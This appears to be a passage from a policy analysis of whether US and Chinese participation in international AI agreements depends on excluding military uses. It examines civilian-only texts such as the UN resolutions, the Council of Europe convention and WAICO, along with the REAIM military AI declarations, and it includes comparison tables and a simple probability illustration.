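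The sceptics can also cite Jin Liang, a journalist at the state-run Beijing Daily, who explained why China stayed out of the A Coruña declaration, as it had stayed out of the Seoul document. According to Geopolitechs, Jin wrote that China is catching up quickly in military AI and needs to keep "strategic space" to develop and deploy it. That reason would apply equally to a UN treaty. Jin also complained that "responsible use" was too vague, which is an odd objection because China's own papers ask for a "prudent and responsible" approach. Jin was not speaking for the ministry, though, and Li's readout does not give this explanation.

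On a charitable reading, China wants universal rules and objects to those written by a smaller group of states. This fits its texts, in which it has asked for broad participation and consensus since 2021. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University in Beijing, gives this reading some support. Xiao Qian points to China's repeated policy papers and its scientists' part in safety talks as signs that it is open to dialogue. Sun Chenghao wants Beijing and Washington to take their shared principle of human control over nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers and to the UN. He attributes the lack of progress on verification to distrust between the two countries and the sensitivity of the weapons. That would explain, without assuming bad faith, why the Chinese papers avoid the subject.

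But Sun also advises the two governments not to rush into "substantive military dialogues" and sees much more room for cooperation on civilian AI. His advice comes closer to arguing for separate military and civilian tracks than anything in China's official papers. He is a scholar giving advice, though, and he does not say that China would refuse an agreement covering both.

Despite its stated preference for universal forums, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026, with 29 founding members. The body operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19 argues that Beijing uses the phrase "true multilateralism" to justify parallel institutions that it leads. In the same collection, CEIAS researcher Veronika Blablová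 is less sure that the new body is mainly about setting norms, and thinks it may give China a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN. Both were writing about AI governance in general. The body may supplement the UN, since it is open to new members and its mandate includes coordination with UN processes, according to India's World.

China could have refused a declaration negotiated outside the UN because it objected to the forum or because it objected to the limits. A UN text with specific limits would be a better test, especially if it restricted something that China does well. If Beijing objects only to the forum, it would probably negotiate seriously and accept some limits on its own weapons. If it objects to the limits, it would probably look for definitions that exempt those weapons. As evidence that China objects to the limits, critics could already cite the *Working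 paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (China, 2022), which would ban only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. They could also point out that the CCW, where China made this proposal, decides by consensus, so China can block any result there.

Verification would reveal even more. In its white paper, China says that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and that openness about "intentions and policies" matters most, and Li's promise of "policy transparency" at A Coruña follows the same approach. An offer to let outsiders watch a weapons test, or to report accidents involving autonomous systems, would go beyond that approach. Beijing could also take a smaller step without waiting for others, by publishing the rules its commanders must follow before they field an autonomous weapon.

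## AI agreements that leave out military use

The organisation that China launched in Shanghai will deal only with civilian AI, and most AI agreements negotiated between governments since 2023 also leave out military use. If a military carve-out were enough to secure participation, the United States and China should have joined these agreements. The United States accepted every one open to it up to the end of 2024 but has turned down several since. China has accepted nearly all of them.

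| Text | How it leaves out military AI | Binding? | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | Silence | No | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| General Assembly resolution 78/265 (March 2024) | Scope exclusion: "non-military domain" | No | Sponsored | Co-sponsored |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (May 2024) | Silence | No | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| General Assembly resolution 78/311 (July 2024) | Scope exclusion: "non-military domain" | No | Supported | Sponsored |
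| Council of Europe convention (September 2024) | Scope exclusions for defence and national security | Yes, once in force | Signed | Took no part |
| Global Digital Compact (September 2024) | Separate track | No | Joined consensus | Joined consensus |
| Paris summit statement (February 2025) | Silence, apart from a mention of humanitarian law | No | Refused | Endorsed |
| Resolution creating the UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue (August 2025) | Scope exclusion: "non-military" | No | Joined consensus | Joined consensus |
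| Appointment of the Panel's members (February 2026) | Same remit | No duties for states | Voted against | Voted in favour |
| New Delhi summit declaration (February 2026) | Silence | No | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization (July 2026) | Scope exclusion: civilian domain only | Yes, once in force | Did not sign | Signed and ratified |

"Joined consensus" means that UN member states adopted the text without a vote and the government did not block it. This is a weaker sign of support than a vote in favour, because a state can dislike a text and still let it pass.

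### Texts that both governments accepted

The UK government (2023) announced on the first day of its summit at Bletchley Park that 28 countries, including the United States and China, had agreed to the declaration, along with the European Union. The declaration concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and commits governments to little more than further cooperation. Britain had chosen that subject when it called the summit, which is enough to explain why the declaration doesn't mention armed forces, even without a demand from Washington or Beijing. Armies can also use frontier models, so this omission shields them less than an explicit exclusion would. Neither the United States nor China insisted on a clause to settle whether the declaration covered military use.

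The United States wrote the military exclusion into the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which defines "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems, for its own purposes, as those "in the non-military domain". The record for the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) shows that members adopted it without a vote, although DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) reported a unanimous one. DW also reported that China and 122 other countries co-sponsored the American text, so China actively supported it.

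The American drafters had their own reasons to leave military AI out. The resolution is about sustainable development, and its main aims, according to the United Nations account of the meeting, are to bridge digital divides and speed up progress on the UN's development goals. It also followed a 2023 executive order in which President Biden directed officials to lead work on an international framework for AI but left military AI to a separate memorandum. By then the United States was also gathering support for its own declaration on military AI, outside the UN.

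China's resolution followed in July 2024. It called for helping developing countries build AI capacity, covered only the non-military domain, as the American resolution had, and passed without a vote, with American support. Each government limited its own resolution to civilian AI and supported the other's. Neither had to threaten anything to exclude military use, because a sponsor decides what its own draft covers. Published accounts of the two negotiations do not describe anyone else proposing a broader text, so they do not show whether either government would have refused one.

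The Global Digital Compact, which world leaders adopted that September, treats AI mainly as a development and governance issue. It is an annex to the longer Pact for the Future, whose chapter on international peace and security covers military AI and autonomous weapons. Governments that accepted the package therefore accepted text on both subjects, but in separate parts and with no binding duties. The United States agreed to the Compact's commitment to set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.

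China did not endorse one civilian text from these years, the May 2024 Seoul ministerial statement on AI safety, innovation and inclusion. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union endorsed the statement, which set no rules for armed forces. It came from the AI summit that followed Bletchley, which was separate from the REAIM summit held in Seoul that September. Chinese representatives attended the ministerial session, but Beijing gave no detailed public reason for not endorsing the statement. This is a single, unexplained case, so it is only weak evidence against the idea that China joins whenever a text sets no rules for its military.

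### Who kept defence out of the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention is more revealing than the UN resolutions because it would bind its parties and people involved in the talks have described them. Article 3 contains exemptions for national security, research and development, and national defence. A party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities still respect international law and democratic institutions. This exemption is optional, so a government could still apply the convention to its spy agencies. National defence falls outside the convention altogether. The research exemption covers AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

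The security exemption is broad. According to Opinio Juris, it depends on the purpose of the activity, not on the type of organisation carrying it out, so a private contractor building a surveillance tool for an intelligence agency could also be exempt.

The European Commission (2025), in its proposal that the EU conclude the convention, attributes the defence exclusion to the Statute of the Council of Europe. The Statute, the organisation's 1949 founding treaty, puts national defence outside its remit. No state had to ask for the exclusion, because the drafters could not have covered national defence without exceeding the organisation's powers. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, likewise argues that the treaty's scope makes sense only in light of where states negotiated it, but applies this mainly to the rules on public authorities and private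 firms.

The national-security exemption doesn't follow from the Statute, so negotiators had to settle it themselves. In December 2023, after the second reading, the Council of Europe published a draft in which every provision was still subject to reservations (Council of Europe, 2023). Its Parliamentary Assembly had received the next draft by the end of March 2024 (PACE, 2024), and the Council of Europe adopted the final text on 17 May (Council of Europe, 2024).

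Campaigners worried during the talks that trying to attract outside countries would weaken the treaty. ECNL (2023), a European group that works on civil society law, insisted that cooperation with non-members must not bypass the minimum standards of the European Convention on Human Rights. It added that this convention explicitly addresses national security. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* later described the exemptions as "necessary to satisfy multiple nations".

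On national security, the United States does not seem to have been one of those nations. According to Hoxtell, American officials wanted the treaty to cover it but gave way to the European side. The campaigners' worry better fits the clause that lets each state decide whether to apply the treaty to private companies, since the United States made that clause a condition of signing.

That clause casts doubt on the claim that military carve-outs are enough to win a country's participation. If Washington meant what it said about companies, the exemptions for defence and national security would not have secured its signature on their own, even from an administration that favoured international rules on AI.

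The United States signed the convention in September 2024 but has not ratified it. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, wrote in August that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed and none had ratified. There is no public sign that the Trump administration has moved towards ratification. China is not a member of the Council of Europe and took no part in the negotiations, so the absence of its signature is not evidence of whether it wants a military carve-out.

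### Washington's reasons for refusing civilian texts

The American refusals began at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. The summit's statement dealt with access to AI, jobs, energy use and trust. It listed humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, among the subjects for global reflection but set no rules for armed forces. China endorsed the statement, but the United States and Britain did not.

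Vice President Vance's speech at the summit gives the best account of American thinking at the time. He warned that regulation could kill a transformative industry, said that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies, and cautioned other countries against working with authoritarian governments on AI. He did not complain that the statement threatened American military programmes. A British government spokesperson objected that the statement did not deal sufficiently with harder questions about national security, which is almost the opposite of the objection we would expect if participation depended on military carve-outs.

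Within months, the administration's objections had widened from one text to international AI governance in general. *America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House in July 2025, said that international bodies had promoted burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape some technical standards. In September Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He made no exception for bodies that exclude military use, so his position, taken literally, rules out a civilian-only agency as well as one with a military remit.

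The objection extends even to the new UN bodies, which have non-military mandates and cannot impose rules or inspect laboratories. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who write an annual report synthesising existing research. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for discussion.

That mandate probably did not come from Washington or Beijing, though the public record does not settle the matter. Spain and Costa Rica led the drafting, and the Assembly's two earlier AI resolutions had already supplied the wording. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq spoke at the adoption for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, and said the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations. Iraq named the bloc's core priorities as help with AI capacity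 and a real say for developing countries, and did not include military AI among them.

Other forums were also discussing military AI. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) describe how discussions on AI spread across bodies inside and outside the UN during 2025, and how talks on autonomous weapons expanded from Geneva to New York. Drafters could leave military AI to those talks even if no great power told them to.

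The United States did not oppose the two bodies at first. It let the resolution that created them pass by consensus in August 2025, seven months into Trump's second term. It was willing to stand alone, since that same morning it forced a vote on a routine text about UN cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and lost 114 to 1.

By February 2026 the United States had hardened its position. It asked for a recorded vote on the Assembly's appointment of the Panel's members and lost by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay joined it, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* quotes the American representative as calling the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She spoke "with sovereignty in mind" and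 said the UN should return to its core missions, the first of which was international peace and security, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

The United States complained that both the Panel and the Dialogue went beyond what the UN may do. Choosing different experts would not resolve that complaint, and neither did the military exclusion. If anything, the exclusion kept the Panel away from peace and security, the field in which Washington said the UN belonged. The United States did object to the Panel "as currently constituted", which leaves a little room to read its vote as an objection to particular experts. Ukraine abstained for such a reason, objecting to an expert whom Russia had nominated.

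A country can also refuse to support a UN body without ignoring it. CLAWS, an Indian think tank on land warfare, reports that the United States argued at a UN dialogue in July 2026 that heavy rules would stifle breakthroughs. The Global Dialogue held its first session that month.

### China's civilian-only organisation

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the clearest case of China choosing a military carve-out. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed its founding agreement for China on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Magliveras notes that Article 3 expressly limits the organisation's work to the civilian domain, although Article 2, which lists its purposes, has no military exclusion. He describes the organisation as a project that a single state devised and has so far carried out, so it is reasonable to treat the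 limit as China's own choice.

The agreement enters into force after three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, and Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reported that Russia's government had accepted it by 18 November. According to Yicai, a Chinese financial news outlet, China's Foreign Ministry said that China was the first country to ratify and that 38 countries had become founding members.

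This shows that China prefers a civilian remit for an organisation like WAICO, which will match suppliers of AI with buyers, train people, align technical standards and encourage open-source development. Members must pay annual contributions, but Magliveras describes no inspectors and no limits on what members may build. Such an organisation would pose little threat to the Chinese armed forces even without Article 3. China might have left its armed forces out to protect them, or because armies have no place in a body that offers training to developing countries.

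The agreement is open to all states, but the United States has not signed. This is another refusal of a civilian text, but it is much weaker evidence about military carve-outs than the vote on the UN Panel. China proposed the organisation and hosts it. When members cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting decides. If the 29 states that signed in July were the only members, the quorum would be 20, and as few as 14 of those could outvote the rest. The organisation also promotes wider access to AI technology, which US export controls restrict. Any of these would be reason enough for the United States to stay out, regardless of how the charter treated military use.

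### Two American decisions in February 2026

Nine days after the vote on the UN Panel, the Indian government announced who had endorsed the New Delhi declaration. ThePrint's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact adopted* (2026) lists the United States and China among the 88 countries and international organisations that endorsed it. *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, on the Indian government-backed reference site Vikaspedia, gives a later total of 91.

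The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), reproduced by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, opens with the principle of "welfare for all" and treats AI as a source of shared benefits. EU governments received a revised draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), through their working party on telecommunications, which suggests they did not regard it as a security matter.

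These two decisions make the best comparison in the group because the same administration made both within two weeks, and neither text covered military AI or would have bound the United States to anything. The administration accepted one text and voted against the other, so something other than the carve-out must explain the difference.

The most likely explanation is that the Panel is a standing UN body that will publish reports every year regardless of American objections, while the declaration created no comparable authority. The declaration also stresses respect for national sovereignty, which the American representative invoked against the Panel. The administration endorsed the declaration without changing its position on governance. Kratsios, who led the American delegation in New Delhi, repeated there that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

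In the earlier model, C stood for the value of a deal's civilian part to a state. For Washington, that value evidently depends on who administers the rules as well as on what they require. It was positive for a voluntary declaration and negative for a UN scientific panel. An international agency would be permanent and far more powerful than the panel, so excluding military use from its charter would leave the main American objection in place.

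### If the claim is only about necessity

Defenders of the claim that participation depends on a military carve-out can reply that they only called the carve-out necessary, not sufficient. Trager and colleagues, for instance, never promise that a civilian-only body would attract the United States. The reply is fair, because neither the American refusals nor the acceptances show that Washington would accept rules on military AI. Every text it joined in this group left military AI out or handled it elsewhere.

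But the claim is much less useful to anyone drafting a charter if a carve-out is only necessary for participation, not sufficient. Let *p* be the probability that the United States joins an agency with a carve-out, and *q* the probability that it joins one without. The carve-out raises the chance of American membership by *p* − *q*, which cannot be more than *p*. If *p* is 0.2, the gain is at most 20 percentage points, even if the United States were certain to refuse a charter without the carve-out. If *p* is 0.9, the gain could be up to 90 points. Drafters who give up military oversight therefore need some confidence that the civilian charter would succeed, and the refusals since 2025 are a reason to doubt it.

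It is harder to say how much doubt this raises. The civilian texts of these years offered the United States very little in return for joining. An agency that could verify limits on Chinese AI developers would offer much more, and the United States might want that even though it voted against a panel of scientists. The estimate of *p* for such an agency should therefore be higher than the Panel vote alone would suggest, though Kratsios's blanket rejection of global governance lowers it again.

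Defenders might also argue that the United States turned down the civilian texts because their military exclusions were too narrow to protect American forces. The American representative objected to UN involvement in "cross-cutting" technologies that will shape strategic competition, a description that fits general-purpose models. American forces rely on those models, and concern about that reliance is behind NSPM-11's assurance clause.

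The argument may be correct, but it implies a much wider exclusion than the original claim does. The exclusion would have to exempt the leading commercial models, which most advocates of an international agency want the agency to supervise.

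## Voluntary declarations on military AI

Texts specifically about military AI are a better test of whether a carve-out is necessary than civilian-only agreements. Governments have endorsed four prominent ones since 2023, none of them binding. Three came from the REAIM summits, and the United States wrote the other. The United States endorsed three of the four and China endorsed one, so the claim that both governments join only if military uses are excluded does not hold for every kind of AI agreement.

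| Text | What endorsers agreed to | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action (The Hague, February 2023) | General statements about risk and responsibility | About 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| US Political Declaration (revised November 2023) | Ten practices for armed forces | 58 by November 2024 | Wrote and endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Blueprint for Action (Seoul, September 2024) | Broad principles, plus human control in nuclear use | About 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
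| Pathways to Action (A Coruña, February 2026) | National safeguards and voluntary exchanges of information | 35 on the day, 45 later | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

### The text that both governments endorsed

The Netherlands and South Korea organised the first REAIM summit, which brought about 2,000 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society to The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. According to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, 57 states agreed on the summit's Call to Action, including China and every other permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. Courthouse News also named China as an endorser but put the total at 60, with about 20 other attending countries yet to sign. In his closing address, the Dutch foreign minister put it at "more than 60 countries" (Hoekstra, 2023, *Speech by Minister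 Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*).

Some later news reports left out China's endorsement of the 2023 Hague text. A Reuters report that Dawn ran in February 2026 said that around 60 nations, "excluding China but including the United States", had endorsed a "blueprint for action" at the two earlier summits. China did opt out at Seoul, but it had endorsed the Hague text, as DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* correctly reported at the time of the Seoul summit. The Reuters wording implies that China had never endorsed one of these texts, which makes the claim that participation hinges on military carve-outs look stronger than it is.

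The Call to Action from REAIM (2023) has 25 points, none of which contains the word "weapon". In most of them, the endorsers recognise a risk, encourage discussion or invite research. They invite states to write national strategies for responsible military AI but don't say what a strategy should contain. They come closest to a promise about military conduct when they say they "will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions". A commander who approved hundreds of machine-generated targets in an afternoon without checking any could still be accountable in that sense.

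The endorsers also warned that adopting AI too early could cause unintended harm and that adopting it too late could leave a country at a military disadvantage. An army could have carried out almost any plan it had in 2023 without contradicting the text. Governments therefore had little need for a carve-out, and they did not write one. The text mentions national security as a limit only for companies, which should bear it in mind when they share their policies.

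### The declaration that the United States wrote

The United States unveiled its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy on the last day of the summit in The Hague. The first draft included a demand that states keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, which the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* described as a central proposal. No other country publicly signed that draft, according to *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) from CNAS, a Washington think tank. The revised version of November 2023 left out the nuclear provisions, and more than 50 countries had joined by the following March. Dropping the provisions may have helped attract them, but American diplomats had also had months to recruit supporters.

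Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsers of the declaration on 1 November 2023, and Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, reported 47 later that month. The number had reached 58 by 27 November 2024, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Rules of Engagement*. The 58 included Israel and Ukraine but not China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

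Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, go through the text paragraph by paragraph. Both worked at the Pentagon, and Steene had helped to develop the declaration. Its ten measures include:

- legal reviews, or similar steps, to keep the use of military AI within international law;
- oversight by senior officials of applications with serious consequences, including weapons;
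- training, so that operators do not trust a system's output merely because a machine produced it;
- a well-defined use for each system, with rigorous testing for that use throughout its life;
- safeguards against failure, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

States that endorse the declaration say that they "will" implement its measures and release "appropriate information" about how they do so. This wording is firmer than anything in the Call to Action, although it has no legal force. The declaration's scope is also very wide. Steene and Jenks explain that "military AI capabilities" covers weapons, intelligence and advice to commanders, and even payroll and recruitment. American law does not count routine payroll systems as national security systems, so the declaration covers more of the Pentagon's software than the domestic rules for those systems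 do.

The declaration says armed forces should make their systems auditable "by their relevant defense personnel", but Steene and Jenks note that this does not require letting anyone outside a country's own defence establishment examine them. American support for the declaration therefore gives some indication of which practices Washington would accept, but not of whether it would let foreigners check them.

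The United States gives up little by following the practices, because most were already American policy. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who led the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, also wrote the declaration, according to the University of Pennsylvania. Steene and Jenks illustrate the measure on senior oversight with the reviews the directive already required. A government gains from persuading other armies to adopt its existing rules while giving up almost nothing, so M in the earlier model can be positive even for a leading military power.

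China's absence is harder to explain from the measures alone. Its 2021 position paper also asked states to train operators, and it asked that humans be able to suspend weapons, which is similar to the American measure on switching systems off. Beijing may have objected more to joining an American initiative than to these practices, but this is an inference.

In March 2024 the State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries at the declaration's first plenary meeting, where endorsers planned three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). By July 2026 the United States, which had led the work, had "suspended its efforts" on the declaration, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026). There is no public sign, however, that the Trump administration has withdrawn the US endorsement.

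The administration still claims credit for the standards. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), prepared for a UN committee that October, said that the country continued to set "the global gold standard for responsible military use of AI". The administration accepted rules for the American military as long as Americans wrote them, but the statement called efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies "counterproductive".

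### Nuclear weapons in the Seoul text

South Korea hosted the second REAIM summit on 9 and 10 September 2024, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and Britain as co-hosts. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that nearly 100 countries attended. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the resulting Blueprint for Action. China was among roughly 30 that did not.

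The Blueprint (REAIM, 2024) calls it "especially crucial" to keep "human control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The United States had put nearly the same wording in its first draft declaration 19 months earlier and then removed it. Because of the word "informing", the passage would apply to an AI system that analysed radar data and warned a president of incoming missiles, as well as to one that transmitted the launch order.

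The United States proposed the passage, dropped it from its own declaration, and then endorsed it when it reappeared in a document from a summit organised by other countries. The endorsement again required little of the United States, since the Biden administration wrote a similar rule for its own agencies the following month. But the passage concerns the most sensitive US weapons, and Washington wanted it in an international text. A government that would join AI agreements only if they excluded military uses is unlikely to have proposed it.

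Most of the Blueprint's other points are less specific. Endorsers single out weapons, decision support in combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations for particular attention. They encourage legal reviews and measures to build trust between states, and commit to further discussion of testing and oversight. They also reassure defence ministries that work on responsible AI need not hamper research and development. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, nevertheless considered the Blueprint a step up from the Call to Action. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, likewise told Reuters that the first summit had been about creating a shared understanding and that governments were now "getting more towards action".

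China has not publicly explained why it stayed out. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024), the transcript of a briefing held the day after the summit closed, contains only one question about the summit. A Chinese broadcaster asked for details of China's participation and did not mention the Blueprint. Mao said that China had presented its principles and would remain "open and constructive", but gave no reason for withholding its endorsement.

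*Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), an article in the state-run Global Times, accused foreign outlets of hyping China's decision but did not explain it either. The article also reported a speech by the head of the delegation, Ma Shengkun, who urged countries to assess risks, train personnel and avoid an arms race, all of which endorsers of the Blueprint could have agreed with.

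Outsiders have guessed at China's reasons. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) says that China opted out "likely for strategic reasons". Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, told Fox News (2024) that Beijing is wary of any agreement it did not help to design, and that it sees such efforts as attempts to limit its use of AI for military advantage. Helping to write an agency's charter could resolve the first concern, but the second would remain whoever wrote it, and only the second supports the claim that China's participation hinges on a military carve-out.

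A few passages in the Blueprint might have put Beijing off. One is the nuclear passage, but Xi accepted a narrower version of its principle in Lima two months later, so he cannot have objected to it entirely. Another calls for "robust control and security measures" to keep dangerous military AI from "irresponsible actors". A government that resents American export controls might read that phrase as endorsing them, although the Blueprint adds that such measures should not undermine fair access to civilian AI. The Blueprint also acknowledges the American declaration, which China had not joined. South Korean officials said that the two documents had much of their content in common, according to Dawn's *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in military*.

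Israel joined the American declaration but did not endorse the Blueprint, although their content is similar. A government that rejects one text on military AI may therefore accept another, so China's decision in Seoul does not by itself show that it would refuse every such text.

### Neither government endorsed the A Coruña text

Bruun and colleagues note that the organisers postponed the third summit from September 2025 to February 2026. Of the 85 countries that attended in A Coruña, 35 endorsed Pathways to Action on the day, or 41 per cent, which is more than the "around a third" in the opening line of the Reuters report. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) counted 40 endorsers three weeks later, and Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45 by July. The United States and China were still not on the list, but Britain, France and Pakistan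 were, so having nuclear weapons and a large army did not stop a government from endorsing the text.

Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026) is the most practical of the three summit documents. It invites states to review the legality of AI-enabled weapons, write testing requirements into procurement, keep audit trails, report incidents and train operators before they use a system. It suggests that each defence ministry appoint an official responsible for these measures, such as a chief responsible AI officer. It also suggests that countries set up crisis-communication arrangements and visit one another's facilities.

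The document also contains something close to a national-security exception. States should share information about their policies, oversight arrangements and methods of legal review "where consistent with national security". A similar condition applies to the visits. Each government decides what its own security requires, so a state could endorse the document without sharing anything.

Neither the United States nor China endorsed Pathways to Action, even though it contains a clause allowing endorsers to withhold information. This is weak evidence about what such an exception could achieve in a treaty. Pathways to Action is voluntary, so endorsers could have withheld information without the clause. In a treaty that required members to disclose information, the same clause would give them a right they otherwise lacked, and that might be enough to persuade a government to join.

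Unlike the Blueprint, Pathways to Action has no passage on nuclear weapons, which makes it weaker in an important respect. An expert commission set up by the REAIM process had recommended a legally binding agreement on human control of nuclear use, but the endorsers took note of its report without adopting that recommendation. RSIS found the omission unsurprising, reasoning that nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on their arsenals. That explanation does not fit the United States in 2024, when it endorsed such a passage. China did not endorse Pathways to Action even without a nuclear passage, which suggests that the passage was not its only objection in Seoul.

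### The reasons people gave in 2026

The Reuters report from A Coruña gives two explanations for countries' reluctance to sign, neither from an American or Chinese official. Several attendees and delegates said that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, said that some were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. Both remarks are about unnamed countries, so applying them to the United States or China is an inference. Only the discomfort with concrete policies has much to do with military carve-outs.

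The document's wording cannot fully explain the United States' position. The American declaration of 2023 had already included legal reviews, training, testing throughout a system's life and clear responsibility. The new document's incident reports and visits went further, but they were voluntary. The bigger change was that a new administration in Washington was less interested in this kind of diplomacy. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, observed that the United States was stepping back from leadership on the subject, and that both it and China had sent substantially smaller delegations than they had to Seoul. Horowitz helped to build the process, so he is not a neutral observer of its decline, but the smaller delegations fit his account.

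Unease about concrete policies fits China better. Its leadership did not change between 2023 and 2026, and it endorsed only the vaguest of the four texts. Jin Liang, the Beijing Daily journalist who wrote that China needed "strategic space" to develop military AI, gave this kind of reason, but not on the government's behalf. At the summit, Li Chijiang presented China's principles but did not explain its refusal. There are only four cases, and the United States sponsored or influenced some of them, so the pattern could also have arisen because Beijing dislikes texts that others write.

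Brekelmans instead attributed governments' hesitation to a "prisoner's dilemma", in which they want responsible limits but fear being the only ones to observe them. Neither the United States nor China had much reason to expect the other to endorse Pathways to Action. Each might therefore refuse to endorse it but accept the same limits in a deal that bound both. A voluntary summit text cannot provide such a deal, because nobody would verify that the other side was complying.

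The best evidence that US and Chinese participation depends on military carve-outs comes from comparing the A Coruña and New Delhi summits. In February 2026, both governments declined to endorse a voluntary text on military AI in A Coruña. Later that month, both endorsed a voluntary text in New Delhi that did not mention military AI. Both summits took place outside the UN, so the difference in subject is an obvious possible reason for the different decisions.

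But the two texts also differed in other ways. The New Delhi declaration stressed shared benefits and national sovereignty, and it committed governments to less. Because India was the host, the United States avoided a joint statement with European allies during a quarrel with them. Pathways to Action covered only military AI, so it had no civilian benefits to offset a small military disadvantage. A government that refused it might therefore still join an agency that covered both military and civilian AI.

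### Whether endorsements that cost little count as evidence

China and the United States have both joined AI agreements that cover military AI, so the claim that neither will do so is false if taken literally. China joined one, in 2023, and the United States joined three, in 2023 and 2024. The United States wrote one of the three itself and recruited the other endorsers.

Defenders of the view that participation hinges on military carve-outs could argue more narrowly that the two governments tolerate provisions on military AI in a separate forum but would refuse to include them in the same agreement as civilian AI. The REAIM summits are a separate track, so their texts cannot rule this out. However, it is not obvious why a government that accepts a rule at a military AI summit would reject the same rule in a broader agreement. The objection would make more sense if the broader agreement also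 required inspections.

A more common reply, and a strong one, is that the endorsements prove nothing because states gave up nothing to make them. No army had to cancel a weapon because of the Call to Action, and the American declaration mostly described what the Pentagon was already doing. Kahn praised the declaration in CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails* as a set of "common sense agreements that everyone would agree to", and said it could lead towards binding rules. But if everyone would agree to them, agreement is very weak evidence of which states would accept more demanding terms.

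Yet governments acted as if endorsement had consequences. About 30 of the countries in Seoul did not endorse, nor did 50 of the 85 in A Coruña on the day. Endorsing a text gives a government's critics a standard to quote against it and makes stronger versions awkward to oppose later. RSIS treats endorsement of Pathways to Action as a barometer of support for limits on military AI, which would make no sense if endorsing had no consequences. Some of those consequences, however, are diplomatic and unrelated to weapons.

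The same objection applies to the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, which were also voluntary and required just as little of their endorsers. If American and Chinese support for those declarations is a sign that carve-outs bring the two countries in, their support for military texts should also carry some weight.

A rough calculation shows how much weight to give a government's response to a vague military declaration. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a given government is resistant, meaning that it would refuse a binding agency that covered its armed forces. Suppose also that resistant governments endorse the declaration 80 per cent of the time and other governments 95 per cent. These figures are invented for illustration. An endorsement then lowers the chance that the government is resistant only from 50 to about 46 per cent, because most governments of both kinds endorse.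 A refusal raises it to 80 per cent, because a government that rejects so small a commitment probably has a strong objection.

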